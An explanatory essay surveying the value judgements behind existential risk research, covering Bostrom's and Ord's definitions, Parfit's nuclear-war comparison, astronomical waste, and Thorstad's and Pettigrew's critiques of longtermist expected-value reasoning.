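# What values existential risk research should rest on

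## Why research on existential risk needs a value judgement

An existential catastrophe is an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of what its future could have been, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Researchers from philosophy, the natural sciences, law and public policy study which events could do this much damage, how likely each one is and what might prevent it. They usually study threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, environmental collapse and advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these questions are factual, but whether an event would destroy most of what the future could have been depends partly on a value judgement about what in that future was worth having. The field's normative foundation is the set of value judgements researchers use to decide what counts as harm, which harms come first and which responses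 are acceptable. Researchers disagree about what that foundation should be, and some doubt that the field needs a common one.

### How the field arose

People worried about human extinction long before existential risk became a field of study. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces that worry from the "last man" novels of the early nineteenth century to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945. Most of these writers considered one threat at a time. Beard and Torres date the unified field from 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, grouped comets, doomsday viruses, nuclear war and badly programmed machines together and asked whether each would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (now closed) at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at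 Cambridge followed in 2012.

Beard and Torres sort the research into three overlapping waves, which differ in their values as much as in their methods. Bostrom's early work belongs to a wave that drew on two ideas. Transhumanism is the view that it is good to use technology to explore forms of life beyond present human biology, such as much longer lives or minds that run on computers. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people whose existence depends on the choices of people alive now. Combined, these ideas imply that an empty galaxy that could have held vast numbers of enhanced, happy people is an enormous loss. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, critics of this way of thinking, call research built on it the techno-utopian approach.

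After 2009, money and people came into the field from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. This second wave rested on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and did not require a commitment to transhumanism. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the long-run future are the most important feature of the most important decisions. The third wave is pluralist. Its members, some of whom come from disaster studies and environmental science, share no ethical theory, and some reject altogether the idea that one should maximise future value. They study how whole systems fail, whereas earlier researchers looked for single triggers. Beard and Torres place themselves in this third wave, so they are not neutral when they describe the other two as narrow. They also say that many scholars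 have moved between the waves without noticing much change in their own views.

### The standard definitions

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he revised the definition so that the extinction has to be "premature", and the alternative to extinction is "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

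The word "desirable" is new in the definition, but the 2002 paper already used the idea in its category of "shrieks", futures in which some advanced civilisation arises but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom conceded there that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. In one example, he supposes that a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. A smooth transition to a wonderful posthuman world eighty years from now would then be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now alive would die before it came. Bostrom did not endorse this supposition, but he said it raised a deep problem about value, which he did not resolve.

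In a 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. In a 2013 paper, he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that would be fairly benign under some theories of value. The same extinction could therefore count as an existential catastrophe under the later paper but not the earlier one.

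In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia. It excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could recover from them. Ord explains that to lose our potential is to be "locked into a bad set of futures", so his definition depends on which futures count as bad.

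The remaining definition uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives, for example, has an expected value of a hundred lives. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". They reached this definition through two stories about a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth.

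In one story, the regime lasts for thousands of years, with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. If an existential catastrophe simply means extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this is wrong, because the worst of the damage was done when the regime took hold. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe. It works less well for the other story, in which humanity keeps a slight chance of escape. The loss of potential is then not permanent, or not certainly so, but anyone worried about existential catastrophe would still want to prevent the takeover.

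Using expected value removes the difficulty. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is one in a hundred. The takeover cuts the expected value of the future from 100 to 1, which is a catastrophe. If escape later becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is another catastrophe because all the remaining expected value is lost. If humanity does escape, the expected value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

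Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is neater than one based on potential, although Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the two approaches are equivalent on the best understanding of "potential". But it is no more informative about what is good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that "value" in their definition means whatever we care about and want in the world, and they say that "desirable" played the same part in Bostrom's. All three definitions, whether they use "desirable", "potential" or "value", therefore leave open what a good future would contain.

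A concept can still be useful with a blank of this kind. Bostrom compares "existential risk" with "democracy". A jar of pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some real governments are impossible to classify without taking a stand on a contested point. Existential risk also has easy cases. Almost everyone would agree that something had gone terribly wrong if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. Harder cases include a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience, or a splendid human future that does nothing for animals suffering in the wild. Bostrom lists both as possible failures, and whether they are failures depends on how one fills the blank.

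### Nuclear war and the billion quiet years

In one possible future, a nuclear war and the famine after it kill everybody within the next few decades. In another, people live on Earth for as long as it stays habitable, about a billion years. They have fair institutions and good health, and they use no more than the planet can replace. They never develop any major new technology, so nobody settles space, redesigns the human body or builds a digital mind.

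If an existential catastrophe means extinction, these futures have very little in common. The war is an existential catastrophe, but the people in the quiet world don't face one until a billion years later, when the brightening sun makes the Earth too hot to live on.

The typology of 2013 gives another answer. Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, and he states all four in terms of technological maturity, by which he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest that could feasibly be reached:

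- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The nuclear war is a case of human extinction. The quiet world is a case of permanent stagnation, specifically the subclass Bostrom calls "plateauing", in which progress levels off far below maturity. Both are existential catastrophes, and he describes the classes as comparably serious. The classification does not depend on how fairly the inhabitants of the quiet world treat one another or how content they are.

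Bostrom does not discuss an equitable plateau. His example is a stable global regime that blocks technological change, perhaps through mass surveillance. Most people would be glad to avoid such a regime for other reasons. He also doubts that any plateau would last, because the longer it continues, the more likely humanity is to advance beyond it or collapse. These are fair points about how likely an equitable plateau is, but they do not address how to judge one if it came about.

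Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation, unlike flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, have purely descriptive criteria. In a sense they do, since an observer with no ethical views could check whether a civilisation had reached technological maturity. But somebody had to choose maturity as the benchmark, and the reason Bostrom gives for choosing it is about value: a mature civilisation could produce "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives".

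On Bostrom's numbers, that reason is strong for anyone who adds up lives. If a billion people live in the quiet world at any one time, it contains 10^18 years of human life over a billion years. His lower bound for the years that biological humans could live across the reachable universe is 10^34. The quiet world therefore contains about one part in 10^16 of the life that was possible, and the future with the nuclear war contains practically none of it. A total utilitarian who accepts these figures would judge the two futures almost equally bad.

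Few people new to the argument would say so, and there are respectable reasons to resist it. One comes from person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Beard and Torres quote the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that utilitarians should be "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On such a view, the war is a horror because it kills some eight billion people who wanted to go on living, but the trillions of people in the space age who never exist in the quiet world have lost nothing. Someone else might not care how many people ever exist and might think that a billion years of just and sustainable life counts as success.

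For that person, Bostrom's definition and his typology conflict. If the quiet world achieves most of what is desirable, humanity's potential for desirable development has not been destroyed, so there has been no existential catastrophe by the definition, but there has been one by the typology. Bostrom could reply that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, which he already accepts. That would save the classification, but we could no longer infer from "this would be an existential catastrophe" that "preventing this should come first", and people mostly want the term for that inference.

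How the quiet world fares under Ord's definition depends on which potential we mean. Ord writes that the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough to "end disease, poverty and injustice forever", and that humanity might have trillions of years if it could reach the stars. The quiet world does well if we measure potential by what humanity could achieve on Earth, but it loses nearly all of that potential if we include what humanity could achieve beyond it. The definition by expected value has the same ambiguity, since what counts as "a large fraction" depends on the total.

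### Ranking risks and justifying responses

A normative foundation defines what counts as harm and also ranks the risks. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that both world wars, AIDS and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not much changed the total of human suffering and happiness or the long-run fate of the species. He knew they were tragedies for the people in them, but he was measuring them against the whole of the human future, and by that measure a disaster that leaves the future intact counts for little.

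Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher whose work Beard and Torres describe, uses a different measure and gets a different list of risks. She complains that the field has favoured "sexy" risks, such as asteroids, pandemics and artificial intelligence, which strike suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and flatter our ideas about human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks, such as eroding topsoil, scarce fresh water, the loss of species and overpopulation, build up slowly and fit no discipline well. She thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because of what it did to living people, not because of the future it prevented. On that view, most of the moral difference between a disaster that kills everyone and one that kills a great many people disappears.

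Which risk ranks first can depend on whether future people count. Suppose an engineered plague has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody, and a collapse of the world's topsoil has a one-in-ten chance of killing a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors recover completely. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the soil collapse ranks first, with an expected 80 million deaths against 8 million from the plague. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that 10^16 lives are still to come on Earth (a billion people at a time, for a billion years, each living about a century). If those lives count too, the expected loss from the plague rises to ten trillion lives while the loss from the soil collapse stays at 80 million, so the plague ranks first by a factor of more than 100,000.

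The two rankings rest on the same facts about plagues and soil. Real disputes usually involve disagreements about facts as well. Kuhlemann, for example, thinks the slow disasters are much more likely to do serious damage short of extinction. A longtermist could accept that and still want to know whether eroded soil makes extinction more likely later on. Kuhlemann also campaigns on population, which is on her list. Still, better data would not resolve the disagreement while one side counts future lives and the other does not.

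A foundation also has to say what people may do to prevent a catastrophe. The plainest example in the early literature is Bostrom's defence of pre-emptive war. He imagines that a laboratory has built an "assembler", a machine that constructs objects atom by atom. A hate group or a lone psychopath could use one to make tiny robots that copy themselves and consume the biosphere, and no defence against them exists yet. Most states agree to strict controls, but a few refuse. Bostrom argues that the others should first try to persuade the holdouts and, if that fails, use force or the threat of it. He says the usual moral ban on violating a nation's sovereignty "is overridden in this case". He adds that the intervention should go no further than it must, and that it may be right to compensate the people of the country afterwards.

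Bostrom's argument rests partly on the size of the human future, but he also says that the holdout state commits an act of aggression by putting everyone else in such danger. A person who cared only about those now alive could also appeal to self-defence in this way. Counting future people makes a difference when the catastrophe is less likely. Someone who weighs 10^16 future lives will find that a very small chance of catastrophe is enough to justify force, while someone who weighs only the eight billion people now alive will require a much larger one. A person who believes we may never do certain things to others, whatever is at stake, may agree with Bostrom about what the catastrophe is and how bad it would be, but still reject the use of force. By 2013 Bostrom himself was warning that people could exploit speculative risks to excuse self-serving aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies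 or the loss of civil liberties.

### The rival accounts

There are several competing accounts of what should fill the blank in the definitions and how to do the ranking and justifying that go with it. Those who start from long-term value hold that a catastrophe is bad chiefly because of the good that the whole future would otherwise have contained. Others base the protection of humanity on duties that don't depend on counting future lives, such as duties to the living, to the dead whose work we inherited, or to projects that human beings share. Those who start from human flourishing want to protect people's ability to live well as human beings, which involves more than pleasure or satisfied wishes. On a deliberative account, a good future is whatever people would choose after full, informed and careful reflection. Advocates of global justice start from who creates the risks, who bears them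 and who gets to speak for humanity. Some researchers think the field can study catastrophes perfectly well while its members disagree about nearly all of this.

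## Long-term value as the foundation

The view that a catastrophe is bad chiefly because of the future it prevents comes from classical utilitarianism. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that the time at which people live doesn't affect the value of their happiness, so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about contemporaries. He made an exception only because our effects on later generations, and even their existence, are more uncertain. He also held that a population should grow as long as total happiness keeps rising, even if the average falls. Together these claims imply that ending the human race would be an enormous wrong because it would prevent so much happiness.

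### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work shaped the modern debate about future generations, made the point with three outcomes at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984):

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Parfit compared three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between the first two is larger than the difference between the last two, and later surveys have largely confirmed this. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

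Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, estimates how many years of human life would be lost in a war that kills 99% of people and in one that kills everyone. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with ten billion people on it, peace leads to 10^19 years of human life. A war that kills 99% of people loses about 8 × 10^12 of those years if the survivors take a thousand years to rebuild. A war that kills everyone loses all 10^19, more than a million times as many. If the survivors never recovered, the loss would be nearly as great as from extinction, which is why the field's definitions also cover unrecoverable collapse.

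Parfit also argued from the value of science, art and moral progress. Someone who values these highly, but sees little value in the sum of happiness, can rank the three outcomes as he did, because the best of these achievements may still be to come.

### Astronomical waste and Maxipok

Parfit considered a billion years of life on Earth, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks what is at stake if people can leave it. He assumes that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, so it has room for 10^23 people at a time. If each lives for about a century, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed. Far more people could live around each star if they were simulated on computers. Bostrom assumes that one star could power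 10^42 operations per second and that 10^17 are enough to run a human mind, which raises the loss to about 10^29 lives per second.

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" concludes that, for utilitarians, safety matters much more than the speed of technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to speed up or delay their settlement by more than some decades. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years. A ten-million-year delay would then lose 1% of its value, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Any delay we could realistically cause is tiny by comparison, so for standard utilitarians reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The phrase "astronomical waste" has since shifted in meaning. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that writers now usually use it for the loss from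 never expanding, rather than the loss from expanding late.

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok in 2002 and again in 2013. It says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction, so maximin would have us act as if it were imminent and simply enjoy ourselves now. Bostrom intends Maxipok as a guide for directing impartial effort, not as an absolute rule, since there are other moral ends. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, which William MacAskill and co-authors have since argued is a serious mistake.

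### The premises

The argument comes to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity could have a vast future, with at least 10^16 lives still to come, most of them worth living.
2. An existential catastrophe would prevent most of the good in that future.
3. The good in those lives counts in full, however far off they are and even though it depends on us whether they are ever lived.
4. People alive now can make an existential catastrophe less likely, and later catastrophes will not soon cancel what they achieve.
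5. When outcomes are uncertain, we should compare actions by their expected value.
6. Therefore even a very small reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything else we could do.

Bostrom's cautious estimate, which assumes that everybody stays on Earth, is that the future could hold 10^16 lives. On that estimate, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, saves 100 million lives in expectation. His largest estimate, which includes simulated people, is 10^52 lives. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point still saves 10^30 lives in expectation.

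Pettigrew applies the argument to a donor's choice between two gifts. A gift to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom would live another seventy years, so it adds 630 years of life in expectation. The same gift to a fund that works to prevent extinction lowers the chance of Parfit's worst outcome by one in a million billion, which adds about 9,000 years in expectation. On these premises, the donor should choose the fund.

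### How much of this needs totalism

Only the premise that future lives count in full draws on total utilitarianism, and even there the argument needs only a weaker view. Bostrom allows the good to include human flourishing, meaningful relationships, noble character and the appreciation of beauty. He assumes that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also doing well, and that good does not count for less because it comes later. He adds that both conditions can be relaxed. If variety is part of what makes a world good, and extra people add less and less of it, the argument still holds as long as some other large part of the good keeps adding up. He also thinks the argument can tolerate some discounting of the future, but it can't tolerate much. At a constant 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today.

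Average utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, looks like a harder case. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 1. We could raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and add new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian will prefer the second option if it adds enough people, but an average utilitarian never will, because no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

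However, Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that the average has to cover everyone, including the dead and any animals that have welfare. Suppose there are 10^15 such beings in the background, with an average welfare of zero. Raising the welfare of ten billion people from 1 to 2 lifts the average by about 0.00001. Adding 10^13 future people at 1.5 lifts it by about 0.015, some 1,500 times as much. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background grows, average utilitarianism converges with a view that adds up how far each new life is above or below the background average. They think the real background is large enough for this to matter. Even counting only mammals, and weighting each by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, they estimate a past population of about 2 × 10^13, thousands of times the present human population.

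This argument weakens if the future population is much larger than the background population, because the value of adding people then stops growing in proportion to their number. It also implies that adding future people would make things worse if they were worse off than the background average. Still, it shows that someone can reject totalism and reach similar practical conclusions.

Person-affecting views are harder to reconcile with a focus on long-term value. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist in any case. On this view, sudden extinction would have taken an average of about forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That loss is in the same range as the harm from world poverty or disease, so preventing extinction is important but does not override everything else. Bostrom adds that there may be a 1% chance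 that some people now alive will live long enough, through medical advances, to share in the settlement of space and enjoy extremely long lives. Anyone who gives weight to that chance has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but also a reason to want new technology before those people die of old age. Unlike Bostrom's total utilitarian, this utilitarian would accept some extra risk of extinction to get that technology sooner.

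### Four ways to define the loss

The premise that an existential catastrophe would prevent most of the future's good depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Greaves examines four approaches.

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is extinction, which Greaves, like Bostrom in 2013, counts only when it is premature. Nothing has necessarily gone wrong if our descendants evolve into another species or leave an Earth that has become uninhabitable. Her definition is therefore "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This leaves out some outcomes that researchers fear just as much, such as a climate so damaged that the Earth can support far fewer people in every later century.

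A broader definition counts any event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, we often couldn't tell whether a catastrophe had happened. A takeover by a seemingly permanent dictatorship would not qualify if the regime turned out to be short-lived. Seemingly harmless acts might qualify. Suppose you help someone across the road, which shifts the timing of their day by seconds and so changes whom they meet and which children are later born. A century later, one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. By this definition, helping that person across the road was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd, since it gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads.

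Defining catastrophe by expected value avoids this, because nobody could have foreseen the tyranny. But the definition has to distinguish causing a loss from learning about one. Suppose a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, and the public, which had been hoping for a successful revolt, finds out years later. Everyone's estimate of the future collapses when the secret comes out, but the takeover did the damage. Greaves deals with this by asking what would follow if the event happened while the facts it cannot influence stayed the same. Discovering the secret would not make the regime any more permanent, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

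She also restricts the definition to permanent losses. A sadist might create so many tortured people this century that their suffering outweighed all the good expected after 2200. But if life then returned to normal, this would be a different kind of disaster from the ones the field studies.

The last approach, loss of potential, is the popular one. If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, almost nothing destroys it. That future remains possible under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse, and strictly speaking even after extinction, since a freak quantum fluctuation could put every atom back in place. If potential is instead what we could expect if humanity acted as well as it can, a permanent dictatorship hardly reduces it, because people acting as well as they can would not keep one. The remaining option is to weigh every possible future by its probability,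 which makes potential the same as expected value. Greaves therefore thinks the two definitions coincide, and she would drop the word "potential".

Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, which she assumes is enormously bad. Totalism enters the definition through this assumption, which a total utilitarian would normally accept. People who doubt it, for instance because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, can still talk about lost expected value, but they need a different benchmark for the loss.

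### What constant risk does to the sum

Most critics of the argument attack its ethics. David Thorstad, a philosopher, grants the ethics and attacks the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward* (2023) he begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence is worth v. Every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

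v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the entire future is worth 4v, or four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, and these add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

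fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the risk r. When r is higher, there is more danger to remove, but the future saved is shorter in the same proportion. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the chance of survival rises by two percentage points and the gain is 0.1v. The gain is the same if r is 2%.

A gain of 0.1v is still large. At Bostrom's cautious figure of a billion lives per century, it equals 100 million lives. But on Thorstad's model, tiny reductions in risk no longer have enormous value. Suppose r is 20% and an action cuts this century's risk by one trillionth of its level. On Bostrom's calculation, which assumes that all 10^16 future lives will be lived if humanity survives this century, the action saves 2,000 lives in expectation, compared with a thousandth of a life on Thorstad's model.

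The result gets worse for the longtermist if we compare risk reductions of equal percentage points. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%, because a safer world has a longer future to save. On this model, high estimates of risk, such as Ord's one in six for this century, weaken the case for longtermism, though longtermists often take them to strengthen it.

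Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the larger numbers. Suppose the risk is 20% a century and we cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the gain from the cut rises from 0.1v to 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the gain is 60.5v. If value stays constant, even cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth only five ninths of v. Exponential growth would restore the larger numbers, since the sum becomes infinite if value grows by 25% a century or more. But Thorstad thinks such growth cannot last, because at 2.1% a year, income per head would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

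### The time of perils

The best way to avoid this conclusion is for the danger to be temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we get through the next few centuries. Suppose only this century is dangerous, and risk then falls to 0.1% per century. The centuries after this one are worth 999v, so surviving this one is worth 1,000v. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth, or two percentage points, is therefore worth 20v, two hundred times the gain with constant risk. The table gives the gain from the same cut if the dangerous period lasts longer, with risk at 20% per century throughout.

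| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

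Sagan and Ord hope that such a fall will come as humanity grows wiser. Ord describes a civilisation that matures and acquires virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this thin on detail and tries to estimate what unity could achieve. A country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if it acted for all of humanity. For China and India, which each have more than 15%, the number would rise less than sevenfold. Even a twentyfold increase in concern about existential risk would fall far short of what the hypothesis requires.

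Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that existential risk can fall towards zero, an argument Thorstad rates among the best. As societies grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas most people who think risk is high blame technology. Safety research can also create risks. For example, a technique for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to deflect them towards it. The model also describes how a society would act if it allocated its resources optimally, but no society does this.

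The third hope is that people will settle other planets, so that no single disaster can reach everybody. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand. Settling Mars would protect people much less against an engineered plague or a hostile artificial intelligence. Thorstad does not examine the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. This is a sizeable gap, because Ord also estimates that AI is the largest source of risk.

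These objections show that nobody has established the hypothesis. A longtermist can reply that nobody has to, because expected value gives weight to unproven possibilities that aren't very unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that risk will fall to one in a million per century after this century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% for ever, the 10% cut is worth about 200v, nearly all of it from the 1%. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview, reports an estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that works the same way. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, for an expected future of at least ten billion years. A constant risk of 20% per century would give humanity only about one chance in five billion of lasting even ten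 thousand years, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure that humanity won't last that long.

This seems to me a good reply on behalf of the large numbers, but it changes what they rest on.

The argument for basing existential risk research on long-term value began with the size of the future, but it now depends on a small chance that the future will be both long and safe.

### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

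Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that published estimates contain errors, including one in Bostrom's calculation with 10^16 lives. Those lives are spread over a billion years, or ten million centuries, so the reduction of 10^-8 has to apply to the total risk across all of them. To have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long, humanity must keep its risk below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the usual estimates for this century. That is a huge reduction, and later generations, which we don't control, would have to make most of it. If one generation runs a one-in-ten risk, the next 100,000 would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Bostrom's calculation does work if later risk is close to zero anyway, so the objection depends on whether we are living in a time of perils.

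Another error is to treat one risk as the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming humanity would otherwise survive for a million years with a population of ten billion. In one of their three models, this costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all sources, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

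The cost depends heavily on the model. In the model with the highest estimate of biological risk, saving a year of life costs between $250 and $1,000 after both corrections. The best charities do it for less, but many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars. At that cost the spending is easy to justify, though it is no longer astronomically better than the alternatives.

Thorstad's remaining complaint is that longtermists count how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold, when they should estimate how many are likely to live. Women worldwide had an average of more than five children in 1965 and about 2.3 by 2022, and in most rich countries the figure has for decades been too low to replace the population. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than eleven or twelve billion and then fall.

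This dispute has reached the centre of the field. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection that Thorstad edited with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, includes Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism and two chapters that challenge the population figures. In one, as Thorstad reports, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. MacAskill had suggested a future of 5 × 10^16 people, more than a million times as many. In the other, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that, on standard population models, the loss of future lives from a medium-sized disaster, such as a war or famine, may be within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. If so, Parfit's gap between the two wars shrinks from a factor of a million to ten or a hundred.

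Birth rates might recover if groups that have many children come to make up most of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children often don't share their parents' attitude to family size, and that washing machines and shorter working hours have not reversed the decline. But he accepts that projections over centuries are uncertain. This uncertainty matters because even a 1% chance of Bostrom's 10^16 lives is worth 10^14 lives in expectation, which makes thirty billion negligible by comparison.

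But even the optimistic scenarios are sensitive to details. Christian Tarsney has modelled a civilisation that starts to spread through space within a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, reducing the risk of extinction beats ordinary charity if the later risk is below about 1.34% per century. When Thorstad assumes that each colony spends a thousand years filling up before it sends out settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.145%.

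Thorstad also considers digital minds, which could be programmed to want to expand and so might fill the available space when humans would not. Someone who wants the largest possible sum of good lives may then have reason to put the safety of digital populations ahead of that of human ones. Thorstad leaves readers to decide what to make of this implication, which many will find unwelcome.

### What a risk-averse utilitarian should want

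If the case depends on small chances of enormous outcomes, it relies heavily on the premise that we should compare actions by expected value. Pettigrew rejects this premise. He imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, choosing between a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. If each new species gives her as much pleasure as the last, the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. Yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this, in which a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes and less to the better ones.

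He then applies the theory to the human future, with four possibilities. The units are years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | one in a million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | almost all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | one in a thousand |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | one in a billion |

A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for the painless extinction of humanity. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction slightly less likely. This mostly raises the probability of the two better futures, but it also raises the probability of the long miserable one, because efforts to secure a long and happy future may secure one that is long but not happy. By expected value, the donor should give to the Happy Future Fund.

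A donor might be as risk-averse as Sheila would be if she were indifferent between 35 species for certain and an even chance of 100. Under Buchak's theory, the weight on the long happy future then falls from one in a million to one in a billion, while the weight on the long miserable future rises from one in a billion to about 1.5 in a billion. Because the two futures are equally large, the misery now counts for more than the happiness, and slightly raising the probability of both makes the overall prospect worse. Pettigrew calculates that a donor who is any more risk-averse than this should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

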